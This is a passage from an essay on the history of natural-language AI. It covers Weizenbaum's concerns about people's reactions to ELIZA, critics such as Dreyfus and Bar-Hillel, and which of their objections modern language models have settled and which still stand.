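Joseph Weizenbaum, who wrote ELIZA, worried about how people reacted to it. In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), he recalled that his secretary had watched him work on ELIZA for months and knew it was only a program, but after a few exchanges with it she asked him to leave the room. He concluded that a short time with a simple program could cause "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people".

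Specialists had alarmed Weizenbaum as well. In 1966 Colby and two colleagues wrote that a computer system of this kind might treat several hundred patients an hour. Other people took ELIZA as proof that researchers had found a general way for computers to understand language, although Weizenbaum had written in his original paper that no general solution was possible. He argued that even people understand each other only as far as they share experiences. His example was a shy young man who asks a woman to dinner. The words are easy, but understanding them requires knowing what it is to be lonely and to hope for love.

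Weizenbaum's evidence for the delusion was a handful of stories. The psychiatrists who found reasons for PARRY's irrelevant answers are better evidence, because Colby's group recorded their comments as they worked. The psychiatrists had an excuse, though, since nobody had told them about the program. Minsky knew exactly how STUDENT worked, so his sentence about it was not a delusion of this kind, but it could easily have misled his readers.

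Weizenbaum thought people should not hand certain jobs, such as a judge's or a psychotherapist's, to computers even if the computers performed well, because a machine cannot share the experiences that give those jobs their meaning. Unlike Dreyfus's, his main argument did not depend on what programs would fail to do, so a better program would not refute it. A better program would also make his secretary's mistake easier to make.

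### What language models have settled

Some of the criticisms applied only to these programs. Current language models do not take every "times" for multiplication, and they can use a formula more than once per problem. They do not depend on fixed sentence forms, and they accept questions on almost any subject.

Language models have also refuted the claims of impossibility. They have no difficulty with the box in the pen, and machine translation is now good enough that many people use it daily. Dreyfus wrote in 1965 that real progress with language would have to wait for "computers of an entirely different sort", but these models run on digital computers. Papert's complaint about size also looks justified. STUDENT had to fit into about 150 kilobytes, while the largest models consist of hundreds of billions of numbers.

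However, nobody got there by extending programs like STUDENT. Bar-Hillel had also said that machines would never translate consistently well unless they could learn, and language models learn from text, without anyone typing in the sizes of pens and toy boxes. By 1992 Dreyfus himself saw neural networks, from which language models descend, as a more plausible approach than facts and rules. He wrote that a designer trains such a network on examples and then relies on it to respond suitably to new ones, though he added "the designer hopes" in parentheses.

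That hope is still the weak point, and Bar-Hillel's warning still applies to it. Models that scored well on school arithmetic lost accuracy when someone added an irrelevant remark to a problem, such as that some of the kiwis were small. Systems that do well on public databases do much worse on a company's own databases. Far stronger models have since replaced the ones tested on arithmetic, but a high score on one set of questions still has to be checked on another before it supports a general claim.

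Language models affect Weizenbaum's argument the least. They can explain why the young man is nervous and what he hopes the woman will say, which is more than Weizenbaum expected of any program. But he would have replied that a language model has never been lonely, and a better explanation of the young man's feelings would not have changed his mind.
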